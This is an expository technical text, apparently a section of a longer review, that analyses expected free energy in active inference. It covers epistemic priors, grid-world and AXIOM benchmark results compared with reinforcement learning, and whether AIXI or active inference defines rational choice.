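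The agent looks only if the information is fairly reliable. If looking indicates the right state nine times in ten, the information gain falls to 0.37 and $G$ rises to 0.84, so the agent still looks. If looking indicates the right state only eight times in ten, $G$ is 1.01 and the agent waits.

The agent gathers information even if it will never act again, because information counts in its own right. When the bus commuter planned over two mornings, information was worth something only because she could use it on the second.

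### Preferences over states and unknown parameters

A designer can also state preferences over hidden states, with $\hat p(s)$ in place of $\hat p(o)$. Risk then compares predicted states with preferred states, and ambiguity stays the same. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025) present the two versions as distinct cost functions.

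The state and outcome versions can recommend different actions. Suppose the agent in the example has preferences only about which of the two hidden states is true. Neither looking nor waiting changes the state, and both have zero ambiguity, so the state version gives them the same score and the agent has no reason to look. If the state preferences imply the outcome preferences, the state version is never lower than the outcome version. The two are equal if, after any outcome, the agent would reach the same belief about the state whether it started from its predictions or from its preferences, for example when each outcome identifies the state.

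Agents may also be uncertain about a fixed parameter of the world, $\theta$, such as whether the bus line is good or bad. $G$ then includes a third term, novelty, which is the expected information gain about $\theta$:

$$G=\text{risk}+\text{ambiguity}-\text{novelty}.$$

Before the commuter's first ride, her uncertainty about whether the bus will be on time is 0.673 nats. Not knowing which kind of line it is accounts for 0.205 nats of this, and that amount is the novelty of the ride. The other 0.468 nats comes from chance and would remain even if she knew the kind of line.

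The 2025 paper counts the full 0.673 as ambiguity. Subtracting the novelty leaves 0.468, so the novelty only cancels part of the ambiguity. The later version, also called *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026), counts only 0.468 as ambiguity. Subtracting the novelty then leaves 0.263, so learning about the line is a real bonus.

### Preferences written as beliefs

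A preference prior has the form of a belief, but an agent can't update it like an ordinary belief. If an animal expected to be well fed and then went hungry for a month, Bayes' rule would lower its expectation of food. If its preference for food also fell, it would stop looking for any. The agent therefore must not update its preference prior on the evidence, or must at least update it much more slowly than its predictions.

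In practice, the preference prior works like a reward. A designer can turn any reward $R(o)$ into a preference prior by making $\hat p(o)$ proportional to $e^{R(o)}$. The preference cost is then the negative expected reward plus a constant. In the example, the outcome of waiting is worth $\ln(0.4/0.3) \approx 0.29$ nats more than either outcome of looking. The agent still looks, because looking gives it 0.69 nats of information.

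The scale of the rewards therefore matters. Tripling every reward would not change the choice of an agent that maximises expected reward. Here it cubes the preferences, which after rescaling are about 0.23 for each outcome of looking and 0.54 for waiting. $G$ is now 0.78 for looking and 0.61 for waiting, so the agent waits. The formula puts information and preferences on one scale, but the designer sets their relative weight by choosing how strong the preferences are.

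### The dark room

A well-known objection to the free-energy principle is that real animals can't simply be minimising surprise. An agent that wants to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen to it, but animals don't do this.

Defenders reply that surprise depends on the agent's model. An animal that expects light, food and company would find permanent darkness very surprising. Suppose an agent gives darkness a preference of 0.02, food 0.6, and a lit place without food 0.38. Staying in the dark room has a $G$ of $-\ln 0.02$, or 3.91. If leaving gives it an even chance of finding food, the risk is about 0.05 and the ambiguity is at most 0.69. The $G$ of leaving is therefore at most about 0.74, so the agent leaves.

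One objection to this reply is that the modeler supplies the goals. If we give the same agent a preference of 0.9 for darkness, staying scores 0.11 and the agent never leaves. Such preferences might suit an animal that lives underground. The formula fits an animal that leaves and one that stays equally well, so only the preferences explain why each behaves as it does.

Information gain answers part of the objection. An agent with no preferences among outcomes would still leave the dark room if it could learn something outside. But once it had nothing left to learn, the room would be as good as anywhere else.

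The rejoinder matters little to an engineer, who would have to choose a reward function anyway. It is much more serious for the claim that minimising free energy explains why animals seek food. The physical version of the principle takes the preferences from the system's long-run statistics, so no designer has to choose them. But the explanation would then be that an animal avoids the dark because it is rarely in the dark, which is close to restating the observation. A better test would be to estimate an animal's preferences from its physiology, or from one set of choices, and use them to predict different choices.

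### Soft goals, hard goals and intermediate goals

Because an active-inference agent's choices depend so heavily on its preferences, the exact form of those preferences should matter. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, say researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify them. They compared four agents that had to learn to navigate a simple grid. Each agent had either a soft or a hard goal, which determined how strongly it preferred to reach that goal. Half of the agents also had intermediate goals, which Torresan and colleagues call goal shaping.

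A grid of 16 squares shows how the first difference affects $G$. A soft preference might give the goal square a probability of 0.4 and each other square 0.04, which makes being at the goal 2.3 nats better than being elsewhere. A hard preference of 0.97 for the goal and 0.002 for each other square raises this to 6.2 nats. The agent with the hard preference therefore needs to expect almost three times as much information before it will put off reaching the goal.

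The agents with intermediate goals performed best overall, but they learned less about how their actions change the environment because they had less reason to try anything off the route. Their performance supports the rejoinder to some extent, since they had received the most guidance through their preferences, and the designer has to know something about a good route before placing goals along it.

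### Whether $G$ follows from variational free energy

Even with the preferences settled, adding information gain to them needs a justification. Papers on active inference have described $G$ as having the same form as variational free energy, or as following from it. If that were right, an agent that minimises free energy would automatically seek information.

Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley argued in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021) that $G$ does not follow from extending variational free energy to the future. Once an outcome has arrived and the agent has updated its belief exactly, its free energy equals the surprisal of that outcome. Measuring surprisal with the preference prior and averaging over the predicted outcomes gives the preference cost alone. In the look-or-wait example, this is 1.20 for looking and 0.92 for waiting, so the agent waits. $G$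 is lower than this by exactly the information gain, because its formula contains the agent's belief before the outcome, $q(s\mid u)$, where free energy after the outcome would contain $q(s\mid o,u)$.

One could instead treat the future outcome as another hidden variable, since the agent hasn't observed it yet, and free energy then reduces to the risk. An agent that minimised only risk would look rather than wait, but it would be indifferent between looking and watching the random screen, because both score 0.51. Only $G$ both rewards the informative outcome and penalises the noisy one, and neither extension produces $G$.

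Active-inference models usually introduce $G$ through the agent's prior over plans, by making the prior probability of a plan proportional to $e^{-G(u)}$. In the example, this gives 0.46 for looking, 0.31 for waiting and 0.23 for watching the random screen. Torresan and colleagues call this choice of prior one of the key moves of active inference. Minimising variational free energy then favours plans with a low $G$, but only because the modeller has written $G$ into the prior.

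A different function could go in the same place. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, separated active inference into its parts: a method for updating beliefs, a function that evaluates the consequences of actions, and a rule for selecting an action. They found that other motives can replace expected free energy as the evaluating function while many of the original features stay intact. They considered three:

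- Empowerment is how much influence the agent's actions can have on what it later senses. If an agent can bring about any of four distinguishable outcomes, its empowerment is 2 bits, and if it is locked in a dark room, its empowerment is zero.
- Predictive information is how much the agent's past observations tell it about its future ones.
- Knowledge seeking is the goal of the agents that Orseau and others proposed as a remedy for AIXI's lack of exploration.

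Biehl and colleagues also showed that approximate inference is optional, since an agent can use exact Bayesian inference with the same motives. Their result removes the argument that an agent built on variational inference must have $G$ as its goal, but it doesn't count against choosing $G$.

### Epistemic priors

De Vries, Nuijten and their co-authors have tried to answer this by finding a model whose ordinary variational free energy contains $G$. They start with a generative model of future outcomes, states, plans and parameters, together with preferences over states. They then multiply it by three further factors, which they call epistemic priors:

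- $\tilde p(u)$ favours plans that leave many future states open. If a plan leads to either of two equally likely states, it gets twice the weight of a plan that leads to one state for certain.
- $\tilde p(s)$ favours states whose outcomes are predictable.
- $\tilde p(o,s)$ favours outcomes that would change the agent's belief about $\theta$.

The free energy of the enlarged model is

$$F[q]=\mathbf E_q\left[\ln\frac{q(o,s,u,\theta)}{p(o,s,u,\theta)\,\hat p(s)\,\tilde p(u)\,\tilde p(s)\,\tilde p(o,s)}\right].$$

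Each factor in the denominator contributes its negative logarithm. The preference prior contributes the cost of ending up in unwanted states. To turn this cost into risk, one has to subtract the entropy of the predicted states, and $\tilde p(u)$ does so. The second factor adds the ambiguity and the third subtracts the novelty. With the 2026 definitions, the total is

$$F[q]=\mathbf E_{q(u)}\big[G(u)\big]+\text{complexity}+\text{a constant},$$

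where complexity is the divergence of the agent's beliefs from its original generative model. Minimising $F$ therefore trades a low $G$ against the cost of departing from that model.

Unlike ordinary priors, which are fixed before inference starts, the epistemic priors depend on $q$, the belief the agent is trying to find. The agent therefore has to keep adjusting the belief and the priors until they agree.

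Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, rewrite the result without these circular priors. They show that the same objective is the free energy of the model with only the preference prior, plus the following correction at each step $t$:

$$2H(o_t\mid s_t,\theta)-H(s_t\mid s_{t-1},u_t)-H(o_t\mid s_t).$$

$H$ is the average uncertainty about the first variable given the others. The factor of 2 appears because $H(o_t\mid s_t,\theta)$ occurs once as the ambiguity and once in the novelty. For the commuter's first ride, the two terms about outcomes give $2\times0.468-0.673=0.263$, which equals ambiguity minus novelty.

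### The planning correction

Minimising this objective still differs from planning, because ordinary inference penalises an agent for making definite choices. Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms, each with ten buttons. In room A, one button gives a reward of 2 and the others give 0, and the agent knows which button gives the reward. In room B, every button gives 1. The agent should enter room A and press the button that gives 2.

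An agent that infers its actions with a uniform prior over buttons enters room B with probability 62%, which is the best trade-off between complexity and reward. Pressing one particular button out of ten with certainty would add $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, of complexity, which is more than the extra reward.

In 2024, Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proposed a correction that adds the uncertainty of the agent's action in each state, $H(u_t\mid s_{t-1})$, to the free energy. This removes the penalty for making a definite choice rather than a random one, so the agent enters room A. Nuijten and colleagues combine this planning correction with the epistemic ones and argue that proper planning with $G$ needs both.

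They also describe the planning correction as a remedy for optimism, in which an agent plans as if chance events will go its way. The correction removes only some of this optimism. According to the theorem behind their method, the corrected objective, before the epistemic terms are added, scores an action by the logarithm of the average of $e^R$. A 10% chance of a reward of 5, and otherwise nothing, scores 2.76, while a certain reward of 1 scores 1. The agent therefore takes the gamble, even though the gamble's expected reward is 0.5. If every reward were a tenth as large, the agent would take the certain reward, so the result again depends on the strength of the preferences.

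### The grid-world experiments

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries first tested the epistemic priors in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of its two arms. A cue below the junction shows which arm holds the reward. Over 200 episodes, the agent with epistemic priors always visited the cue and always found the reward. An agent without them never visited the cue and found the reward 48% of the time, or 52% with the planning correction. Two existing methods that use $G$ also found the reward every time.

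The maze isn't a clean test of the desire to learn, because an agent that merely disliked noise would also have a reason to go to the cue. The agent's observations are predictable at the cue and random everywhere else, so ambiguity alone makes the cue 0.69 nats better than any other location.

A second maze had unreliable movements and moved the agent to a random place after it had seen the cue, so no fixed plan could work every time. The agent with epistemic priors again scored 100%, while an existing method that compares fixed plans by their $G$ scored 61%. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, examined the reason for this difference in a slightly different version of the maze. Their agent succeeded in 98% of episodes. When they stopped it from planning later actions that depended on later states, it still visited the cue every time but succeeded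 in only 1% of episodes, because it couldn't plan to use what it learned there.

The third test was a larger grid, where the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nine squares around its position. It reached the goal in 89% of episodes whether it used the epistemic priors or only the planning correction, compared with 4% with neither. It took about 31 steps on average with the epistemic priors and 27 with only the planning correction.

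*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* uses three other grid worlds that separate ambiguity from novelty:

- In Frozen Lake, the agent has to avoid holes that it can sense only roughly. Scanning costs a step but makes all later observations almost exact, so it lowers ambiguity.
- In RockSample, there are three rocks, and taking one brings a reward if it is good and a penalty if it is bad. Checking a rock gives a single noisy reading. The agent can also leave at any time for a reward of 1.
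- In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold among hidden dangers. A scan sharpens its senses for one step and only narrows down the possible layouts.

The table gives the averages over 1,000 episodes.

| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning correction and the term for state uncertainty | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
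| Earlier method with epistemic priors but no novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All corrections | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In Frozen Lake, the earlier method does as well as the full one because an agent that avoids ambiguity already has a reason to scan. In RockSample, only the agent with the novelty term checks any rocks. It collects 98.7% of the good rocks, while all the other agents go straight to the exit.

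These differences are large, but the comparison favors the full method more than it appears to. All these agents hold their belief about $\theta$ fixed while planning, so they can't foresee that a reading would let them choose better later. The commuter could foresee this, and she took the bus for the information without any bonus for curiosity. An agent that planned as she did could have reason to check rocks just to get the reward. The experiment therefore shows that a novelty term can make up for this missing foresight, but not that an agent with full foresight would need one.

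The experiments also don't show whether the planning correction is needed. The paper's abstract mentions ablations without it, but the only method tested without it lacks the epistemic corrections too, so the experiments can't separate the two effects. In the earlier experiments, the agent with epistemic priors had no planning correction and still scored 100%, 100% and 89%. The worlds in both papers are small, and the full method needs a setting that the researchers adjusted by hand for each environment.

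### Derived or written in

De Vries and colleagues overstated their result in 2025 when they wrote that planning with $G$ "arises naturally" from minimising variational free energy. The theorem builds $G$ into the priors and doesn't derive it from anything more basic. These epistemic priors contain exactly the terms that ordinary free energy lacks, and the 2026 version says they are "constructed so that" $G$ appears.

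The same construction would work for almost any goal. Multiplying an agent's model by a prior proportional to $e^{-C(u)}$ can make the agent minimise some function $C(u)$. With a suitable $C$, the agent would seek empowerment or avoid the colour red, and it would still be minimising variational free energy. This applies to priors the point Biehl and his co-authors made in 2018. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* comes close to accepting it, since it treats the corrections as one of three modelling choices and says that they are the only commitment specific to active inference.

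The encoding is still useful because it lets one procedure handle perception, learning and planning, and lets researchers use approximation methods that already work for variational inference. A derivation would need an independent reason for an agent to have these particular priors. The physical argument about strange particles is one attempt to supply such a reason, but it applies only to systems that meet its conditions, and writing epistemic priors into an agent doesn't show that the agent meets them.

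## Active-inference agents compared with reinforcement learning

Researchers usually judge active inference against reinforcement learning, since both are ways of building agents that learn to act. A designer can choose an active-inference agent's preferences so that the same actions minimise $G$ and maximise reward. Whether the agent then finds those actions depends on how it plans.

### When minimising $G$ maximises reward

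Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, proved when the two goals agree. They start with an agent that sees the state of its world at every step and knows how likely each action is to lead to each next state. The designer again turns each state's reward, $R(s)$, into a preference, this time with a number $\beta$ that sets how strong the preferences are:

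$$\hat p(s)\propto e^{\beta R(s)}.$$

Because the agent sees the state, there is no ambiguity, and $G$ consists only of risk. For a plan $u$, this works out as

$$G(u)=-\beta\,\mathbf E[\text{total reward}]-H(\text{future states})+\text{a constant},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the predicted sequence of states. As $\beta$ grows, the reward term swamps the entropy term. In the limit, the plan with the lowest $G$ also has the highest expected reward, and entropy only breaks ties, in favour of plans that leave more futures open.

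The theorem therefore applies to an agent whose preferences are so strong that almost nothing else affects its choices. It shows that active inference can reproduce reward maximisation, but gives no reason to expect active inference to earn more reward, because in this limit information has no value of its own.

### A two-step problem

Suppose the commuter changes jobs and has to cross the city. She can walk, for a guaranteed reward of 0.65, or take a shuttle, which drops her at the north or the south station with equal probability. At the north station, the train from platform 1 goes to her office, for a reward of 1, and the train from platform 2 goes the wrong way, for a reward of 0. At the south station, the platforms are swapped. She knows all this and will see which station she has reached, so the best policy is to take the shuttle and then the correct train.

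The standard active-inference scheme compares only plans that are fixed in advance. "Shuttle, then platform 1" gets her to the office half the time, and so does "shuttle, then platform 2", so each has an expected reward of 0.5. The scheme gives each plan a weight of $e^{-G(u)}$, adds up the weights of all plans that start with the same action, and takes the action with the largest total. With $\beta=10$, and leaving out a factor that all plans share, the totals are

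$$\text{shuttle: } 4e^{5}\approx 594,\qquad \text{walk: } 2e^{6.5}\approx 1{,}330,$$

so she walks. If $\beta$ were below about 4.6 she would take the shuttle, but only because its outcome is less predictable, which raises the entropy.

The standard scheme values the shuttle as if she would choose a platform without looking at the station's name. If she were already at a station, the same scheme would pick the correct train, because only one step would remain and there would be no later choices to misjudge. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the scheme is optimal for a horizon of one step. For longer horizons, it can fail whenever the best later action depends on a chance event.

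Sophisticated inference, which Friston and colleagues published in 2021, starts from the last step instead. For each state the agent might be in, it finds the action with the lowest $G$, and uses the result to score the actions one step earlier:

$$G(a_t\mid s_t)=\text{risk of the next state}+\mathbf E\big[\min_{a} G(a\mid s_{t+1})\big].$$

In the example, the commuter would take platform 1 at the north station and platform 2 at the south, so the shuttle has an expected reward of 1 and she takes it for any positive $\beta$. Sophisticated inference closely resembles backward induction. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the two coincide, so sophisticated inference earns the highest possible expected reward over any finite horizon.

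If the agent can't see the state, it has to plan over its future beliefs. For each observation it might receive, it works out what it would then believe and do. The commuter planned this way when she decided to take the bus again only after a punctual ride. Da Costa and colleagues extend their result to hidden states, provided the agent's inference is exact. In the limit, such an agent still gathers information, but only if it expects to use it to get more reward.

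The published version of sophisticated inference approximates its beliefs to save computation, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it. Da Costa and colleagues still expect it to do far better than the standard scheme on most reward tasks. The second maze in the previous section supports this expectation, since the agent almost always failed when its later actions couldn't depend on later states.

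### The cost of looking ahead

An agent with four actions has about a million plans to compare over ten steps, and about a trillion over twenty. Planning over beliefs takes even more computation, because the tree of possibilities also branches at every observation. With five possible observations per step, ten steps give about $10^{13}$ branches.

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce this cost, each of which gives something up.

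- Tree search, which MC-AIXI-CTW also uses, samples only some of the possible futures, so it can miss a rare but important outcome.
- Pruning drops a plan once its running total of $G$ is far above the best one found so far. It loses plans that start badly and end well.
- Dynamic programming works backward and stores one result for each situation, so that it needn't repeat the calculation for every plan that passes through it. Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*, applied it to expected free energy and reported savings of several orders of magnitude. With 100 visible states, four actions and twenty steps, a table needs only 8,000 entries. If the states are hidden, an exact table needs an entry for every belief the agent might reach, and the number of those can also grow exponentially.
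- Message passing splits the model into small linked parts that exchange beliefs with their neighbours. It replaces one distribution over everything with local beliefs that have to agree only where the parts overlap. This is exact if the links form no loops, and otherwise usually an approximation.
- A neural network can learn to output the choice that a search would have made. It is fast, but it may choose badly in situations unlike those it was trained on.

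Model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of its world and plans with it, has the same difficulties as active inference. Model-free methods avoid them by learning directly which actions do well in which situations, but usually need more experience.

### AXIOM on small games

Da Costa and colleagues report that in earlier tests, active-inference agents often, though not always, matched or beat reinforcement learning, with marked improvements in environments that kept changing. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) also describes their performance on standard benchmarks as often comparable. The two reviews cite several of the same studies, so they aren't independent evidence.

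*AXIOM* (2025) reports a more demanding test. AXIOM is an agent built by researchers at the company VERSES and several universities, and it learns simple video games from the pixels on the screen. Its model has four parts:

1. The first part groups the pixels of each frame into objects.
2. The second assigns each object a type based on its colour and shape.
3. The third holds a library of simple movements, such as falling or bouncing, that all objects share.
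4. The fourth predicts which movement comes next and what reward follows, given the object's position, the nearest other object and the agent's action.

Each part grows when it can't explain an event well. Every 500 frames, AXIOM also tries to merge similar entries in the fourth part. For example, if a ball has hit the bottom of the screen at a few points and brought a penalty each time, merging those entries can teach AXIOM that the whole bottom edge is bad. To choose an action, AXIOM simulates between 64 and 512 possible futures and follows the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which combines predicted reward with information gain.

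The developers compared AXIOM with BBF, which is model-free, and DreamerV3, which learns a model of its world. Both are reinforcement-learning agents that use neural networks and are known for learning from little data. Each agent played ten games for 10,000 steps per game, with ten separate runs. The table gives the mean total reward for these agents and for two reduced versions of AXIOM.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | AXIOM without merging | BBF | DreamerV3 |
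|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −87 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −34 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −67 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 165 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 141 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | 45 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 48 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 197 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −45 | −96 | −55 |
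| Average | 71 | 85 | 37 | 2 | 2 |

AXIOM beat both baselines in six games, tied with the better one in two, and came last of the three in Cross and Drive. The developers' claim that it did as well or better in every game is therefore too strong, at least for the mean scores. But its lead in Gold and Hunt was very large, and it used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

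The result is about fast learning. The developers confirmed that the baselines improved with more experience in the games where they had seemed to play no better than chance. The developers also designed the games and ran all the agents, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication.

### Structure or expected free energy?

The reduced versions help separate the possible causes of AXIOM's success. The version without information gain had a higher mean score than the full version in eight of the ten games, and it beat both baselines in nine. Many of the differences between the two versions are small compared with the variation between runs, so they don't show that information gain generally does harm. It helped in Bounce, but in Gold, according to the developers, it drew the agent towards informative situations that lost it points.

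An agent that learns a model and then picks the plan with the highest predicted reward is a model-based reinforcement learner by any ordinary definition. AXIOM without information gain is such an agent, and it has the best average in the table. Its lead over the baselines cannot come from information gain. It most likely comes from the model, which starts out assuming that the world consists of objects with a few shared ways of moving, as the worlds of these games do.

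Two further results fit this explanation. Removing the merging step cut the average score by almost half. When the developers gave AXIOM more prior knowledge, by specifying how close two objects have to be to affect each other and tuning that distance for each game, its mean score rose in nine of the ten games.

The test may still understate the value of exploration. The developers chose games that people can learn within minutes and that don't depend on difficult exploration, and 10,000 steps leave an agent little time to use the information it gathers. The merging step also uses an expected free energy to decide which entries to combine, so the idea did contribute to AXIOM's learning, though by simplifying the model rather than by choosing actions.

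Results differ on tasks built around exploration. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, 2026) studies an agent that knows neither how reliable its sensors are nor exactly what its actions do. Such agents usually treat their beliefs about these unknowns as independent of what they will observe, which simplifies the calculation but removes the motive to learn. Suppose an agent has a count of one for each of two possible sensor readings, so it expects each with probability one half. If it imagines getting the first reading, its estimate for that reading should rise to two thirds. Under the independence assumption, the estimate stays at one half, so the agent concludes that it has nothing to learn.

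Waldeck restores the link by giving each imagined step its own copy of the agent's current beliefs. Updating one copy doesn't change the others, so the agent can assign the full value of a first visit to several imagined visits to the same place. Frequent replanning limits this overcounting. On two grid tasks, the agent reached the goal in every episode, while similar planners without the full correction learned less or took a risky route. Removing the information-gain terms confirmed that they were responsible for the agent's success.

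Waldeck designed these tasks so that only an agent that learns its model can find the safe route. Waldeck also compared the agent with other message-passing planners rather than with reinforcement learning. The agent's beliefs about its sensors and actions stay fixed during planning, so the information bonus may only compensate for missing foresight, as in the rock-checking experiment in the previous section.

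These tests suggest that built-in structure explains most of AXIOM's advantage over deep reinforcement learning. Expected free energy helps when a task depends on information whose value the planner would otherwise overlook. None of the tests compares AXIOM with a reinforcement learner that has the same object model on a task that requires exploration, which would be the fairest way to measure what $G$ adds.

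### Who supplies the model and the preferences

Da Costa and colleagues assume in their theorems that the agent already knows its world and the reward. Waldeck's agent learns the probabilities, but the designer still lists the possible states, actions and observations. AXIOM learns more, since it finds the objects and their movements itself. Its developers acknowledge that they engineered the assumptions behind this learning, and they would like future versions to discover such assumptions from data.

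Preferences are harder to learn, because the data don't show which outcomes the agent should prefer. AXIOM takes them from the game's score, as a reinforcement learner would. Paul and colleagues call the choice of preferences a main obstacle to using active inference in complex environments. With their method, the designer still has to choose a final goal, but the agent learns which earlier states are worth reaching.

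De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, regards hand-written rewards as a weakness of reinforcement learning, because it is notoriously difficult to write one that produces the right behaviour in every condition a robot may meet. In active inference, the agent's preferences are part of its probabilistic model instead. This may make it easier for the agent to reason about them, but someone still has to choose them. The preferred states in his sketch of a robot football team include good scoring positions and defensive cover, and a designer or some training process would have to give the robots these preferences.

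De Vries has a stronger argument about uncertainty. An agent whose only measure of uncertainty is a single "surprise" number can detect that it is uncertain but not what it is uncertain about, so it can't work out which action would help. A footballer who can't see the ball should move to where the view is better, which requires beliefs about where the ball might be. He accepts that reinforcement learners can also have such beliefs and explore deliberately, but says designers often add these abilities as separate components.

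De Vries also argues that message passing suits robots, because they face deadlines, failing sensors and changing power supplies. A robot can stop the calculation at any moment and act on its current beliefs, and with less power it exchanges fewer messages. These engineering advantages are plausible, but the football team is only a sketch, and he offers no benchmark comparisons with other methods.

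### How far the results scale

No published active-inference agent seems to have worked at a scale near that of current large language models, which typically have billions of parameters. AXIOM's largest model in these tests has 1.6 million, and its games use single-coloured shapes. The small size is partly deliberate, since AXIOM updates its model in about 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But modelling a few moving shapes with little compute doesn't show that the same methods could model a street or a conversation.

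Da Costa and colleagues described scaling as an outstanding problem for active inference, and the newest experiments are still small. Waldeck's used grids. *JAXbounce* (2026) introduces a Pong-like benchmark and reports results for more than 10,000 agents across different noise levels and planning horizons. The benchmark is meant to give active inference with continuous movements a shared test, which the field had lacked. AXIOM's developers name Atari games and Minecraft as later targets, both of which DreamerV3 had already played.

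## Does either model define rationality?

As an earlier example shows, an AIXI agent and an active inference agent can choose different actions even when they have the same beliefs and rewards, so the two models can't both define what is rational for such an agent.

### The same problem in both models

World A has a weight of 0.8 and world B has 0.2. Action L gives a reward of 0.5 in both worlds, while R gives 0 in world A and 1 in world B. This time the agent acts only once. The expected reward is 0.5 for L and 0.2 for R, so AIXI takes L. R would reveal which world the agent is in, but the agent has no later step in which to use that information.

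Now give an active-inference agent preferences proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward. With $c$ for a constant that both actions share, its expected free energies are

$$G(L)=-0.5\beta+c,\qquad G(R)=-0.2\beta-0.50+c.$$

The 0.50 is the information gain in nats, since R removes all of the agent's uncertainty about the world. R is worse than L by $0.3\beta$ in preference, so the agent tries R if $\beta$ is below about 1.67. With $\beta=1$, $G$ is 1.18 for L and 0.98 for R. With $\beta=3$, $G$ is 1.74 for L and 2.14 for R, so the agent takes L.

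AIXI would also try R if it had more than four steps left, but only to gain later rewards. The active-inference agent with $\beta=1$ tries R even on its last step.

If only reward matters, this is a mistake that loses 0.3 on average. But *Active inference* (2019) says the two frameworks have fundamentally different objectives, and AIXI can be given the free-energy agent's objective. Suppose AIXI maximises a utility function over histories instead of reward, and this function adds a bonus for each outcome equal to the logarithm of the factor by which it raised the probability of the true world. After R, a reward of 1 brings a bonus of $\ln(1/0.2)$, or 1.61, and a reward of 0 brings $\ln(1/0.8)$, or 0.22. The average bonus is 0.50, so R is worth 0.70 and this version of AIXI chooses it. Conversely, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) notes that removing the information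 gain from $G$ leaves expected utility. The two agents therefore differ in their objectives rather than in how they reason.

The goal may still be strange. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, covers it and offers the agent a look in exchange for reward. If the agent's model includes the coin as a hidden state, looking is worth 0.69 nats, so with $\beta=1$ the agent would give up as much as 0.69 units of reward to see each coin, even if the coins affect nothing else. People also pay to learn things they will never use, so this isn't obviously irrational, but a designer who wanted only reward shouldn't build this agent.

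### The emptiness charge

A more serious objection is that almost any behaviour can count as rational under either model. Part of the argument comes from complete-class theorems, which Abraham Wald began proving in the 1940s. The simplest case has finitely many possible worlds and fixed payoffs. A rule for choosing is dominated if another rule, possibly a randomised one, does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. The theorem for this case is that every undominated rule has the highest expected payoff under some prior.

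In the example, L is best if world B's weight is below one half and R is best if it is above, so neither choice shows that the agent is irrational. But the theorem excludes some choices. Suppose a third action, M, pays 0.3 in world A and 0.6 in world B. Neither L nor R beats M in both worlds, but choosing L with probability 0.7 and R otherwise does, paying 0.35 in A and 0.65 in B on average, so no prior over these two worlds makes M best. An observer can justify M only by changing the payoffs or adding another world.

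Friston and colleagues state the theorem more broadly, saying that for any behaviour and any preferences, some prior makes the behaviour Bayes-optimal. M is a counterexample if the worlds and payoffs are fixed. Friston and colleagues also accept that nobody can determine whether such a description fits a system's internal states, because outside observers cannot see them.

No policy is dominated when all computable environments are considered, as the earlier result on Pareto optimality showed, and the dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy. Leike and Hutter prove that if the agent's lifetime is finite, some universal prior makes AIXI follow even an uncomputable policy, because a finite table can hold all the actions that matter.

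Under every universal prior, AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter also point out that it succeeds at predicting sequences if it maximizes only the next reward, because the threat of later punishment then can't affect its choices.

Active inference leaves the modeller free to choose the preferences as well as the prior. According to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), any system of a certain class that reaches a steady state will appear to behave Bayes-optimally under a loss function derived from the system's own generative model. If we base the standard on what the system usually does, the system can hardly fail to meet it.

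### Do constraints on priors restore the content?

*Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* calls the free-energy principle an unfalsifiable tautology. The principle's defenders already treat it as mathematics, so it should be judged by whether it helps anyone find good models.

*Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) suggests judging a principle by how simple its models are. It compares the principle of least action in physics with an invented "Principle of Prime Action", under which every particle moves so that a quantity called the action is a prime number. For any observed path, some formula for the action makes this true, so no observation could refute the principle. Least action is still the better principle because it usually leads to simple formulas.

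We can apply the same test to behaviour. Listing 1,000 choices between two actions takes 1,000 bits. Suppose a simple prior and reward function, which together take 100 bits to describe, predict 95% of the choices. Recording the exceptions takes about 286 more bits, for a total of 386. A dogmatic prior saves nothing, because it has to include the policy, which would be shorter to describe directly. Using a different universal machine might add 100 bits to the explanation, but it would still save more than 500.

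This makes the models informative again as descriptions of an agent that has already made many choices. It helps less in setting a standard of rationality, because an agent choosing its first action has no past choices for a prior to fit but still needs a prior. A preference for short programs doesn't reliably exclude dogmatic priors, because the dogma may itself be a short program. AIXI therefore defines what is rational given a prior, and active inference defines it given a prior and preferences, but neither establishes which prior a rational agent must have.

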